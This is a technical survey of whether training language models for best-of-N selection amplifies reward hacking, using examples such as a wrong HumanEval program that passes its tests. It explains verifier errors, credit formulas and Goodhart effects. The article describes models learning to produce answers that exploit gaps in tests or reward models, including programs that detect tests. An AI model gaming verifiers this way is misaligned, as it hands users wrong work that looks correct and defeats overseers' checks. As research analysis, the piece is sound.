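# Does training a model for best-of-N selection amplify reward hacking?

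## Best-of-N selection, verifier errors and what "amplify" means

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model by using more computation when it runs. The system draws N answers to the same prompt, a second program scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The scoring program may be a set of unit tests for code, a checker for mathematical answers, or another neural network trained to predict human ratings. Ordinary training improves the average single answer, without regard to this selection step. Since 2024, several research groups have trained models so that the selected answer is good, regardless of the other N − 1. Because scoring programs make mistakes, a model trained to get at least one high score in N tries could learn either to produce correct answers more reliably or to produce the particular wrong answers that score well.

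### A wrong program that passes its tests

One of the 164 short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark is to write a Python function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) examined a program that ChatGPT wrote for this problem. The program finds the shared elements and sorts them, but its last line converts the sorted list to a set and back to a list before returning it. Python sets don't keep order, so this can undo the sorting.

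HumanEval's tests miss the bug. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the program correctly returns [2, 3]. The *EvalPlus Poster*, from the same group, shows that it fails on two copies of [6, 8, 1], returning [8, 1, 6]. The usual Python interpreter happens to list a small set of small whole numbers by their remainders when divided by eight, so 2 and 3 come out sorted but 8 comes before 1.

Suppose best-of-N uses HumanEval's tests to score N = 4 candidates. Two crash, one is correct, and one is the program above. The last two pass every test, so a system that breaks ties at random returns the wrong one half the time. If the four include the wrong program but no correct one, the system returns the wrong program every time, because it still gets a perfect score.

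HumanEval has fewer than ten tests per problem on average; Liu and colleagues built an extended version with more than seven hundred. Tests for competition problems also miss errors. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a task in which a program repeatedly removes two neighbouring numbers from a list and adds up the differences, aiming for the largest total. Two programs passed all the benchmark's tests for this task, but on a new list of seven numbers one gave 159 and the other 167, because the second did not properly enforce the rule that the numbers be neighbours.

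### Policies, verifiers and rewards

A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. Researchers call this distribution a policy and write π(y | x) for the probability of answer y to prompt x. The verifier is the program that gives each answer a score, r(x, y). *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) defines best-of-N as drawing N answers, y₁ to y_N, from π and returning the one with the highest verifier score. The answers users receive therefore follow a different distribution from the answers the model writes.

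Chow and colleagues distinguish the verifier's score r from the true reward R(x, y), the quality the score should measure. The two may coincide, but they note that the verifier is usually a model trained to predict R, and its score is then a proxy reward. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, sort verifiers by whether they accept wrong answers. A proof checker is an oracle because any proof it accepts is correct. Unit tests and language models acting as judges are imperfect verifiers because they accept some wrong answers. An exploit is a wrong or bad answer that the verifier scores as good. It need not be deliberate. For example, ChatGPT's list function is an exploit of HumanEval's tests, although it looks like an ordinary mistake.

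Experimenters rarely have the true reward, so they choose a stand-in. Liu and colleagues' extra tests are one example. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one large reward model as the "gold" standard, trained other reward models on its labels, and used those as proxies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models from different families grade answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, and used their unanimous judgment as the reference.

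Reinforcement learning on a reward works by trial and adjustment. The policy generates answers, a reward function gives each a number, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The goal is the policy with the largest expected reward for one random draw. Many set-ups subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in the standard objective that Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, take as their point of departure:

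expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from it. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over answers drawn from the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a trained model always gives one answer, and the starting model gave that answer a probability of one in ten, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

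Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, the owner of a household robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the robot earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the second plan leaves the owner with more clean rooms.

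Other authors use the term differently. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, count each incorrect answer the verifier accepts as a hack, which is an exploit in the vocabulary above. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a process in which optimization shifts probability towards answers with high proxy reward while true quality declines. Overoptimization is the regime where further optimization raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. A model can produce many exploits without being in that regime. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an exploit may exist before any optimization begins, or may raise the proxy reward without changing the quality of the work.

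### Three ways to train for selection

Ordinary reinforcement learning is selection-unaware because it maximises the expected reward of a single sample. Selection-aware training maximises the expected reward of the selected answer instead. The two objectives can favour different models. Suppose one policy's answers all earn 0.6, while another's earn 0.9 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The first has the higher average, 0.6 against about 0.23. But if a reliable verifier picks the best of 16 answers, the second policy's expected reward rises to about 0.89, because all 16 answers are unlikely to fail. Balashankar and colleagues describe training for the average and then deploying with selection as a mismatch between training and use.

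A model trained on a selection-aware objective can be said to anticipate selection, but only in the sense that the objective includes the selection step. The model need not represent the verifier or reason about its weaknesses. Wahi likewise observes that an optimizer that keeps whatever scores high can exploit a verifier by concentrating probability on its errors, without representing those errors anywhere.

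For verifiers that pass or fail an answer, the usual selection-aware quantity is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes. For graded scores, it is max@k, the expected highest score among k samples. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) describes selection-aware training as maximizing the best reward in a set of samples rather than the average. Training algorithms for these quantities differ mainly in how they estimate the gradient. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) train for max@k on code, using the fraction of passed tests as the score. They distinguish this from training a model to imitate the output of best-of-N, where the trained model produces a single answer and no selection takes place.

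An objective of this form doesn't specify how to judge whether an answer is good. The sorted-list task can illustrate three distinct arrangements, with HumanEval's short test suite as the verifier and the extended suite as a proxy for ground truth.

In the first case, the verifier selects the answer and its score is also the training reward. The short suite both picks a program and sets the reward, so the faulty list function earns as much as a correct one. Bagirov and colleagues use unit tests for both purposes. Balashankar and colleagues develop their method with one reward model for both, but use a separate judge in their experiments. Hou (2026) remarks in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that the same verifier is often both training reward and selector, and that researchers usually study the two uses separately.

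In the second, the verifier still selects the answer, but the policy is trained on that answer's true reward. The short suite picks a program and the extended suite grades it. If the short suite picks the faulty function, the reward is zero, even if the batch also contained a correct program. In Chow and colleagues' method BoN-RL-V, for example, a learned verifier chooses among candidate solutions to mathematics problems, and the reward depends on whether the chosen solution is correct. This training needs a way to check correctness that the deployed system lacks, such as a set of problems with known answers.

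In the third, developers train the policy for pass@k with a reliable check and then deploy it behind a weaker verifier. Training uses the extended suite, so the faulty function counts as a failure. The short suite's errors affect what users receive but not what the model learns. Chow and colleagues provide examples of this too. They trained the variants BoN-RL-S and BoN-RLB with the true reward in place of the verifier, then tested them with a learned verifier selecting the outputs.

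### What "amplify" compares

Selection-aware training amplifies reward hacking if it leads to more hacking than selection-unaware training does, given the same starting model and the same verifier for selection afterwards. Looser comparisons mix this effect with others. Even without further training, best-of-N can return more exploits than a single draw, because taking the top score favours candidates whose scores are too high (the winner's curse). Ordinary reinforcement learning against a faulty verifier can also increase exploits. Wahi calls any such growth "amplification" and measures it by how much the gap between proxy and true reward has widened since the base model. By that measure, a selection-aware model might show a lot of amplification and still hack less than its selection-unaware counterpart.

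The comparison also requires a choice of metric, and there are at least three options. The candidate exploit rate is the share of single samples that are exploits, which reflects what the model has learned to write. The selected exploit rate is the share of returned answers that are exploits, which reflects what users get. The third option is the average true reward of the selected answer.

These can point in different directions. Suppose that the verifier only passes or fails answers, that it never fails a correct one, and that the system picks at random among those that pass. Moya and colleagues write p for the probability that the verifier accepts a sample and q for the share of accepted samples that are hacks. The candidate exploit rate is then p·q. For a single prompt the selected exploit rate is q·(1 − (1 − p)^N), the chance that anything passes at all, multiplied by the chance that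 the winner is an exploit. Here are invented figures for two models trained from the same start:

| | Selection-unaware | Selection-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that pass (p) | 60% | 20% |
| Exploits among passing samples (q) | 30% | 50% |
| Candidate exploit rate | 18% | 10% |
| Selected exploit rate, N = 4 | 29% | 30% |
| Selected exploit rate, N = 16 | 30% | 49% |
| Selected answer correct, N = 16 | 70% | 49% |

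The selection-aware model hacks less on single samples. At N = 4 the two models return exploits at nearly the same rate, and at N = 16 the selection-aware model returns far more. Once at least one sample is almost certain to pass, only the share of exploits among passing answers matters, and that share is lower for the other model. Swapping the column headings would reverse the conclusion. Moya and colleagues warn of a related problem: q can fall while the probability of a hack rises, so they designed their method to target that probability.

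The exploit rate and the true reward can also rise together. Suppose training takes a system from 30% correct answers and 70% obvious failures to 80% correct answers, 10% exploits and 10% obvious failures. The selected exploit rate has risen, and so has the true reward, at least if an unnoticed wrong answer is exactly as bad as a noticed one. Stroebl and colleagues don't assume this. They value a correct program at 1, no program at 0, and a program that wrongly passes at between 0 and −8, depending on the application.

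With graded scores, there may be no sharp line between an exploit and a merely overrated answer, so researchers have to construct one. Mahmoud and colleagues look at the criteria that the training verifier marks as newly satisfied since the previous checkpoint, 25 training iterations earlier. Their exploitation rate is the weighted fraction of these new credits that all three reference models reject. They regard this rate as a lower bound because a credit isn't counted as exploitation if even one reference model accepts it.

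All of these measures require a check that is independent of the verifier. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would not have seen the errors they studied if they had used the same tests for selection and evaluation. Hou encountered this problem with some models trained only on a reward for correct formatting. An evaluation that reused the training reward reported their formatting rate, close to 100%, as accuracy.

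Finally, a comparison between two trained models depends on what is held equal. The N used in training may differ from the N used afterwards, and the table shows how much the second can matter. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence from the starting policy to compare different optimization methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can transform behaviour and add little. Selection also adds divergence. The best-of-N distribution lies up to ln N − (N − 1)/N nats from the policy that supplies the candidates, or about 1.8 nats for N = 16, so matching two models' divergence before selection is a different experiment from matching it after selection.

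It is easiest to compare the models after equal numbers of training steps, but a model may learn more slowly under one objective than the other. A selection-aware model with few exploits after 200 steps might still have few after 2,000, or it might not yet have had time to find them. Gao and colleagues mention the proxy reward as another possible measure of how much a model has been optimized. Matching the models on proxy reward shows how much true quality each delivers at the same score, which is closer to what a developer who can see only the score would want to know.

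## Training objectives that take selection into account

Each reinforcement learning update moves the model's parameters along ∇ log π(y), the direction that makes the sampled answer y more probable, multiplied by a number called the answer's credit. Negative credit makes y less probable. In ordinary training, the credit is the answer's own reward, usually minus an average over other answers. Subtracting such a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected value, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on y. Most selection-aware methods keep this update rule but make the credit also depend on the other candidates.

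### Training through the verifier's choice

Chow and colleagues start from the objective

J(π) = E[R(x, y)], with y drawn by best-of-N from π under the verifier r.

In their mathematics experiments, R is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, while r is the verifier, a separate small language model trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They use R as the reward partly so that the policy can learn to tolerate the verifier's errors.

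The obstacle is the selection step. Best-of-N returns a maximum, and which candidate is the maximum can jump abruptly. Chow and colleagues therefore replace the best-of-N distribution with a smooth approximation, a "tilted" version of the policy:

π_bon(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(λ_N · Q(x, y))

Q is the answer's win rate, the chance that the verifier scores it at least as high as a fresh answer from the same policy. The constant λ_N is set so that the tilted policy has the same KL divergence from π as best-of-N does. It grows with N, from about 4.9 at N = 4 to about 33 at N = 32. The tilted policy is a decent but not exact approximation of best-of-N. Best-of-4 makes the top answer 4 times as likely as under π and the median answer half as likely, whereas the tilted policy multiplies these probabilities by about 5.0 and 0.42.

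With this approximation the gradient of J, which Chow and colleagues call BoN-RL, has two parts:

∇J = E[∇ log π(y) · (R(y) − b)] − λ_N · E[∇ log π(y′) · 1{r(y′) > r(y)} · (R(y) − b)]

Here y is the selected answer, y′ is an ordinary sample from the policy, and b is the average true reward of selected answers. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the verifier scores y′ above y, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose N = 4, the selected solution has a verifier score of 0.8, and 60% of selected solutions are correct, so b = 0.6. If the selected solution is correct, it gets credit of 0.4, and any sampled solution scoring above 0.8 gets about −2. If it is wrong, it gets −0.6, and solutions scoring above 0.8 get about +3. A solution with a high verifier score thus loses probability when it would have displaced a correct solution and gains probability when it would have displaced a wrong one. The policy learns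 about the verifier's ranking although the verifier's score is never a reward. This training requires more sampling, because N solutions yield only one reward. Chow and colleagues also train a second network to estimate b.

BoN-SFT applies the same idea to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. For an expert solution y, it maximises

log π_bon(y | x) = log π(y | x) + λ_N · Q(x, y) − log Z(x)

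The first term is plain imitation. The second rewards the model for making the expert solution more likely to be selected, by moving probability away from answers that the verifier scores higher. The last term normalises the distribution, which subtracts the same update computed for the answers that best-of-N already returns. Chow and colleagues took their expert solutions from a larger model and kept only the correct ones, so these solutions serve as a true reward.

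### Checks that only pass or fail

The mathematics simplifies when a single pass-or-fail check both selects and rewards. Write p for the chance that one sample fails. Best-of-N fails only if all N samples fail, so the objective for one prompt is 1 − p^N, which is pass@N. In the method BoN-RLB, Chow and colleagues give selected answers that pass the weight

N · p^(N−1) / (1 − p^N)

For N = 4, the weight on a success is 0.53 when half the samples fail and 8.5 when nine in ten fail, so a success on the harder problem counts about sixteen times as much. For N = 32, the weight is practically zero when half the samples fail, because 32 tries will almost certainly include a success.

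Selected answers that fail get the weight N · p/(1 − p). The paper's lemma adds this term, but its pseudocode subtracts it. Differentiating 1 − p^N confirms the plus sign. Failing answers then get positive credit, but passing answers get more, and only the difference matters because probabilities must sum to one. The minus sign matches the paper's description of training as moving probability away from wrong answers. It doesn't change the direction of the update for each problem, but it multiplies the size by (1 + p)/(1 − p), which is 3 at p = 0.5 and 19 at p = 0.9. Another variant, BoN-RLB(P), learns only from correct answers, with a weight between 0 and 1.

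*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) gives a clearer form of the same gradient. For a single prompt, the gradient of pass@K is the ordinary gradient multiplied by K · p^(K−1), where p is the probability that one sample fails. With K = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 at p = 0.9, 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.1.

For any one prompt, pass@K training updates the model in the same direction as ordinary training, and only the size of the update differs. If the check is faulty, both objectives give an exploit that passes the same credit as a correct answer. But pass@K training gives relatively more weight to prompts where passing answers are rare.

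Practical algorithms often optimise something slightly different from the stated target. The widely used GRPO algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average and divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, for pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO in effect maximises 2 · arcsin(√ρ), where ρ = 1 − p is the pass rate. They also find that a popular adaptation of GRPO to pass@K maximises (2/K) · arcsin(√pass@K) when groups are large. Both quantities rise whenever the pass rate does, so these algorithms also change only how much weight each prompt gets.

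The methods of Chow and colleagues differ in what selects and what teaches during training:

| Method | Selects during training | Source of the training signal | Relation to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoN-SFT | Learned verifier | Correct expert solutions | Same verifier selects |
| BoN-RL-V | Learned verifier | True reward of the selected answer | Same verifier selects |
| BoN-RL-S | True reward | True reward of the selected answer | A weaker verifier may select |
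| BoN-RLB | Pass-or-fail true reward | The same check, passing and failing answers | A weaker verifier may select |
| BoN-RLB(P) | Pass-or-fail true reward | The same check, passing answers only | A weaker verifier may select |

The term "true reward" is accurate for mathematics problems with known answers. For programming problems, Chow and colleagues train with test cases instead. If the tests have gaps, the last three methods reward whatever the faulty verifier selects.

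### Sharing credit within a group

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the tilted approximation. They consider any function f of k sampled answers and maximise its expected value. For pass@k and max@k, f is the highest reward in the group. The simplest unbiased method gives all k answers the group's result as their credit, which is very noisy because weak answers get as much credit as the best one. Tang and colleagues reduce the noise by giving each answer only its own contribution:

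credit of answer i = f(all k answers) − f(all answers except i)

When f is the maximum, every answer but the best gets zero credit, because removing any of them leaves the maximum unchanged. The best answer's credit is the gap between its reward and the second-best reward. A pass-or-fail check therefore gives a signal only when exactly one answer passes, and Tang and colleagues note that the signal is strongest when about one sample in k succeeds. They also try subtracting the group's average credit, which makes the losing answers' credit negative and further reduces noise. This version is biased because it optimises the expected best of k − 1 answers instead of k.

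Tang and colleagues leave aside selection by a separate verifier, but their formula covers it. If f is the true reward of the answer the verifier picks (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), the winner's credit is its own true reward minus the runner-up's. A correct answer therefore gets +1 for beating an exploit, while an exploit gets −1 for beating a correct answer and 0 for beating another exploit. If f is the verifier's score instead, the winner's credit is never negative, however bad the answer.

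These rules use exactly k samples. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* describes an estimator that takes any larger number of samples, n, and averages over all groups of k among them. With a pass-or-fail check, every passing answer gets a reward of k/n. A failing answer gets k/n multiplied by the chance that k − 1 samples drawn at random from the others include a pass. With four samples, one pass and k = 2, the passing answer gets 1/2 and each failing answer gets 1/6. With three passes, every pair contains a pass, so all four answers get 1/2 and the model learns nothing.

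For graded rewards, take four programs that pass 20%, 50%, 60% and 90% of the tests, again with k = 2. Four programs form six pairs, and each program belongs to three of them. Its credit is the sum of the best scores in its three pairs, divided by six:

- The 0.9 program is the best in all its pairs: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9)/6 = 0.45.
- The 0.6 program beats two partners and loses to one: (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9)/6 = 0.35.
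- The 0.5 program gets (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9)/6 = 0.33.
- The 0.2 program also gets (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9)/6 = 0.33, all of it from its partners' scores.

The preferred version of the estimator then removes what each partner would have scored alone. That leaves only the margins by which a program beats its partners, again divided by six. For the 0.9 program this gives (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.3)/6 = 0.23. Applying the same kind of baseline for other values of k shows how the credit moves:

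| Share of tests passed | k = 1 (ordinary training) | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Ordinary training makes the two weakest programs less likely. At k = 2, the 0.2 program gets no credit and the 0.5 program gets a little. At k = 4, all the credit goes to the winner, which matches Tang and colleagues' rule. The winner gets the same credit even if it reached 0.9 by exploiting a gap in the tests. With a graded score, unlike a pass-or-fail check, the choice of k can change which answers to the same prompt gain probability.

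Bagirov and colleagues derive the same weights in a different way and extend them to reused samples. Many training systems update the model several times on one batch, so later updates use answers from a slightly older version of the model. An exact correction multiplies each group's best score by the ratio of new to old probability for every answer in the group, which becomes impractical with many groups. Since the ratios stay close to one, Bagirov and colleagues write each as 1 + δ and keep only the sum of the δs. Their reward is the share of tests passed, because an all-or-nothing reward gave the model too little to learn from.

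These estimators treat reliable and faulty rewards the same way. If the reward comes from comparing outputs with known mathematical answers, the policy trains on a reliable check, though a developer may later use a weaker verifier to select among its outputs. An incomplete test suite used for both training and selection at deployment rewards the policy for the same outputs it later selects, including incorrect ones that pass.

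### Reshaping a reward model's scores

Open-ended tasks such as summarising a text have no answer key, and a reward model's scores may not be comparable between prompts. For these tasks, Balashankar and colleagues maximise the chance that the trained model's best-of-N answer beats the starting model's best-of-N answer, according to the reward model, minus the usual KL penalty.

1. **Calibrate.** For each training prompt, draw answers from the starting model (100 in their experiments). Replace an answer's raw score with its quantile u, the share of those answers it beats, counting ties as half. The starting model's own answers are then spread evenly between 0 and 1.
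2. **Transform.** Apply an increasing function Φ to u.
3. **Train.** Run ordinary reinforcement learning with Φ(u) as the reward.

The training objective accounts for selection only through Φ. For single samples, the right choice is the identity, Φ(u) = u. An answer at quantile u beats a fresh answer from the starting model with probability u, so the average of u is the win rate.

With best-of-N on both sides, a small improvement at quantile u matters only if two things happen. The trained model's other N − 1 answers must fall below u, or the improved answer wouldn't be selected. The starting model's best answer must also lie right around u, or the improvement wouldn't change who wins. Multiplying the two chances, and counting all N candidates, gives the slope that Φ should have:

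Φ′(u) = N² · F(u)^(N−1) · u^(N−1)

F(u) is the share of the trained model's answers that lie below u. For N = 1 the slope is 1 everywhere, so the function is again the identity. At the start of training F(u) = u, so for N = 4 the slope is 16u⁶. Improving an answer from the median to the top then raises the reward 127 times as much as improving one from the bottom to the median. Under Φ(u) = exp(10u) the ratio is 148, so the two functions have a similar shape, nearly flat at low u and very steep near the top.

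The ideal Φ changes as training changes F. Balashankar and colleagues compute it by updating each in turn until both stop changing. They find that setting Φ to exp(10u) gives almost as good a trade-off between win rate and KL divergence for best-of-4. When ties are negligible, the calculation doesn't depend on the reward model or the starting model, so they can choose Φ before training.

A steep Φ magnifies small errors in u. For 100 samples, the bound that Balashankar and colleagues use guarantees only that the estimated quantiles are within about 0.14 of the real ones, with 95% probability. Near the top, an error that large would change exp(10u) by a factor of almost four. But the estimated quantile can't exceed 1, so an exploit with a very high raw score gets no more reward than any other answer that beats all 100 samples. This is one reason for the claim that rank-based rewards resist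 hacking.

This derivation uses the same reward model to select answers and to reward them, so a bad answer that it ranks near the top gets a far higher reward under exp(10u) than a good answer that it ranks in the middle.

### Teaching one sample to imitate the winner

Best-of-N distillation, by contrast, aims to make selection unnecessary at deployment. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model whose single answer follows the same distribution as the best of N answers from the starting model, using a fraction of the compute at deployment. The mathematics is still close to that of selection-aware training.

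Let u(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. If exact repeats are rare, the best-of-N distribution is

π_BoN(y) ≈ N · π_ref(y) · u(y)^(N−1)

The solution to the standard KL-penalised objective is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(reward/β). This matches the best-of-N distribution if the reward is ln u(y), the logarithm of the quantile, and β = 1/(N − 1). The penalty strength β is therefore 1/3 for N = 4 and 1/15 for N = 16, so a larger N means a weaker penalty for leaving the starting model.

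The logarithm has almost the reverse shape of exp(10u). Improving an answer from the 10th percentile to the median adds 1.61 to the reward, while improving it from the median to the top adds 0.69. This suits a model that gives one answer, since no other candidate can make up for a bad one. A model trained for best-of-4 can produce three poor candidates and still succeed if the fourth is excellent and the verifier selects it.

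Sessa and colleagues train the policy to match this distribution by using two methods together. Supervised training on best-of-N winners encourages the policy to cover every kind of winning answer, but on its own it can leave the policy too spread out. Reinforcement learning on the log-quantile concentrates the policy on the most likely winning answers, which can collapse its variety if no other method is used.

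Sampling many answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, so the practical algorithm, J-BOND, repeatedly trains the policy to imitate the better of only two. Both come from an "anchor", a slowly updated copy of the policy. The policy's own answer gets a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both anchor samples and 0 otherwise. This constant gives a median answer the correct average reward, ln 0.5, because both anchor samples beat such an answer a quarter of the time.

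Repeatedly imitating best-of-2 compounds the selection. Ten perfect rounds would amount to best-of-1,024 from the starting model, and N keeps growing as long as training continues. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N eventually causes overoptimization. Selecting among the trained model's answers multiplies N further, so best-of-4 from a perfect imitation of best-of-16 gives the same distribution of answers as best-of-64. The reward model's scores determine the winners and are the only source of reward, so nothing in BOND's objective corrects the reward model's mistakes.

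### Several policies instead of one

Some work from 2026 refines the existing estimators. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) mentions a new baseline by Takashiro and colleagues that makes max@k gradients less noisy. It also mentions a method by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues for answers with several separate rewards, which trains on random combinations of those rewards.

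Mahajan and colleagues train k policies together and take one answer from each, instead of drawing every candidate from one policy. Independent samples from one policy often repeat each other. If a problem has five useful approaches and the policy is equally likely to use each, five samples cover all five less than 4% of the time. To limit the computing resources needed, the k policies share one frozen language model and differ only in small sets of added weights, called adapters.

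The objective is still pass@k, now equal to 1 − p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k, where p_i is the failure rate of adapter i. Adapter i's gradient is its ordinary gradient multiplied by the probability that all the others fail. This lets the adapters specialise without an explicit reward for being different.

In practice, Mahajan and colleagues use a rule that gives a signal more often than Tang and colleagues' rule, which gives none when two or more answers are correct. If m of the k answers are correct, one of them, chosen at random, gets credit of 1 − m/k and the rest get nothing. This rule is biased, because if all the adapters were identical, it would raise the sum pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@k/k instead of pass@k alone.

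Mahajan and colleagues train with a correctness check and leave selection by a verifier to future work. Under the exact pass@k objective, a faulty check would affect several adapters trained together differently from a single policy. The objective scales each adapter's training signal on a problem by the chance that all the other adapters fail it. Once one adapter reliably passes the problem with an exploit, that chance is close to zero for the rest, so they get almost no training signal to solve it properly.

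## Theory of selecting from a fixed model

If the policy doesn't change, best-of-N can only choose among answers the policy already writes, so it can't teach the model an exploit. A larger N only changes how often the highest-scoring kinds of answer reach the user, so its effect depends on how good those answers really are.

### The winner's curse

The simplest model treats the verifier's score as the true reward plus random error. Suppose the true reward R of the policy's answers to one prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_R. The error is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_ε, and is independent of R. The score then has standard deviation √(σ_R² + σ_ε²).

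Let m_N be the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is about 1.03 for N = 4, 2.07 for N = 32 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. The winning score averages m_N · √(σ_R² + σ_ε²). On average, a score divides between true reward and error in proportion to their variances, so the true reward of the selected answer averages

m_N · σ_R² / √(σ_R² + σ_ε²)

With σ_R = σ_ε = 1 and N = 32, the winning score averages 2.93, of which half (1.46) is true reward and half is error. The errors average zero across all 32 candidates, but picking the highest score favors answers with positive errors, an effect called the winner's curse.

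*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same split for systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one with the best measured result. It also shows that an acceptance threshold can create a bias even when there is only one candidate. For example, if a harmful change has a true effect of −1 and the measurement error has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the error averages 1.53 among measurements that make the change look beneficial.

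Selection still helps in this model, even though the curse makes the score misleading. A single draw has an average true reward of 0. With N = 32, selecting with the noisy verifier raises this average to 1.46, and a perfect verifier would raise it to 2.07. At N = 1,000, the noisy verifier raises it to 2.29. Even if the error's standard deviation is three times that of the true reward, best-of-32 gains 0.65, and the gain keeps growing with N.

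Hou tested how random errors in a pass-or-fail verifier affect selection, using 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school math questions. About 21% of the answers were correct, and selection with accurate verdicts gave 77% accuracy. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random reduced this to 53%, and flipping 30% reduced it to 29%. Flipping half gave 21%, the same as choosing at random. A few flips lower accuracy this much because some questions have few correct answers. If only one answer in 32 is correct, a 10% flip rate lets about three wrong answers pass, and the system returns the correct one about 27% of the time.

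### Heavy-tailed errors

The steady gain in the normal model depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An answer with true reward v needs an error of s − v to reach a score of s, so better answers need smaller errors. How much this helps them depends on the shape of the error distribution. The table gives the factor by which an answer of true reward 2 is more likely than one of true reward 0 to get a particular score.

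| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 3,000 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | about 66 million | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | about 3 × 10¹⁶ | 7.4 | 1.5 |

Under normal error, the better answer's advantage grows with the score. Under Laplace error, whose tails fall exponentially, the advantage stays constant, so the gain from selection levels off. Student's t has a heavy tail, meaning large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential. We can then infer little about an answer from an extreme score except that its error was extreme.

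*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for answers that score above a threshold, which is close to what best-of-N selects as N grows. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of these answers falls back to the policy's ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

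"Catastrophic" here means that strong selection ends up no better than no selection. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into the paper, took the word from "catastrophic forgetting", where a model loses a skill completely. With independent error, the expected true reward can't fall below that of a single draw, because a better answer is always more likely to be selected.

The theorem describes what happens as N goes to infinity, and this behavior may appear only far beyond any practical N. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated selection with N up to 512, a bounded true reward and several kinds of error. Normal error never produced a downturn, Laplace error produced plateaus, and Student's t error with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom always produced a downturn. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward must also return to its average eventually, but it was still rising at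 N = 512. The return to average follows N^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At N = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30.

Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of two real reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 short texts written by a Llama model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They conclude that the errors probably have light tails. If so, overoptimization of such reward models needs another explanation, and they suggest that the errors depend on the quality of the answer.

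### Errors that depend on the answer

Readers of the blog post also doubted that error is ever independent of true reward. One gave the example of judging human happiness by counting smiling faces, which works in ordinary circumstances but fails in a world full of artificial faces. Similarly, a verifier may be accurate for most answers but wrong about one kind, such as programs that detect the tests.

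Even normally distributed scores can then produce a decline. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes selection as a contest between the highest scores of correct and incorrect answers, and shows that selection can favour incorrect answers if their scores vary more. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the incorrect answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Correct answers score higher on average, but at a score of 4, incorrect answers are about six times as common. Best-of-3 selects a correct answer 59% of the time, but best-of-32 does so only 28% of the time, compared with 50% for a single draw.

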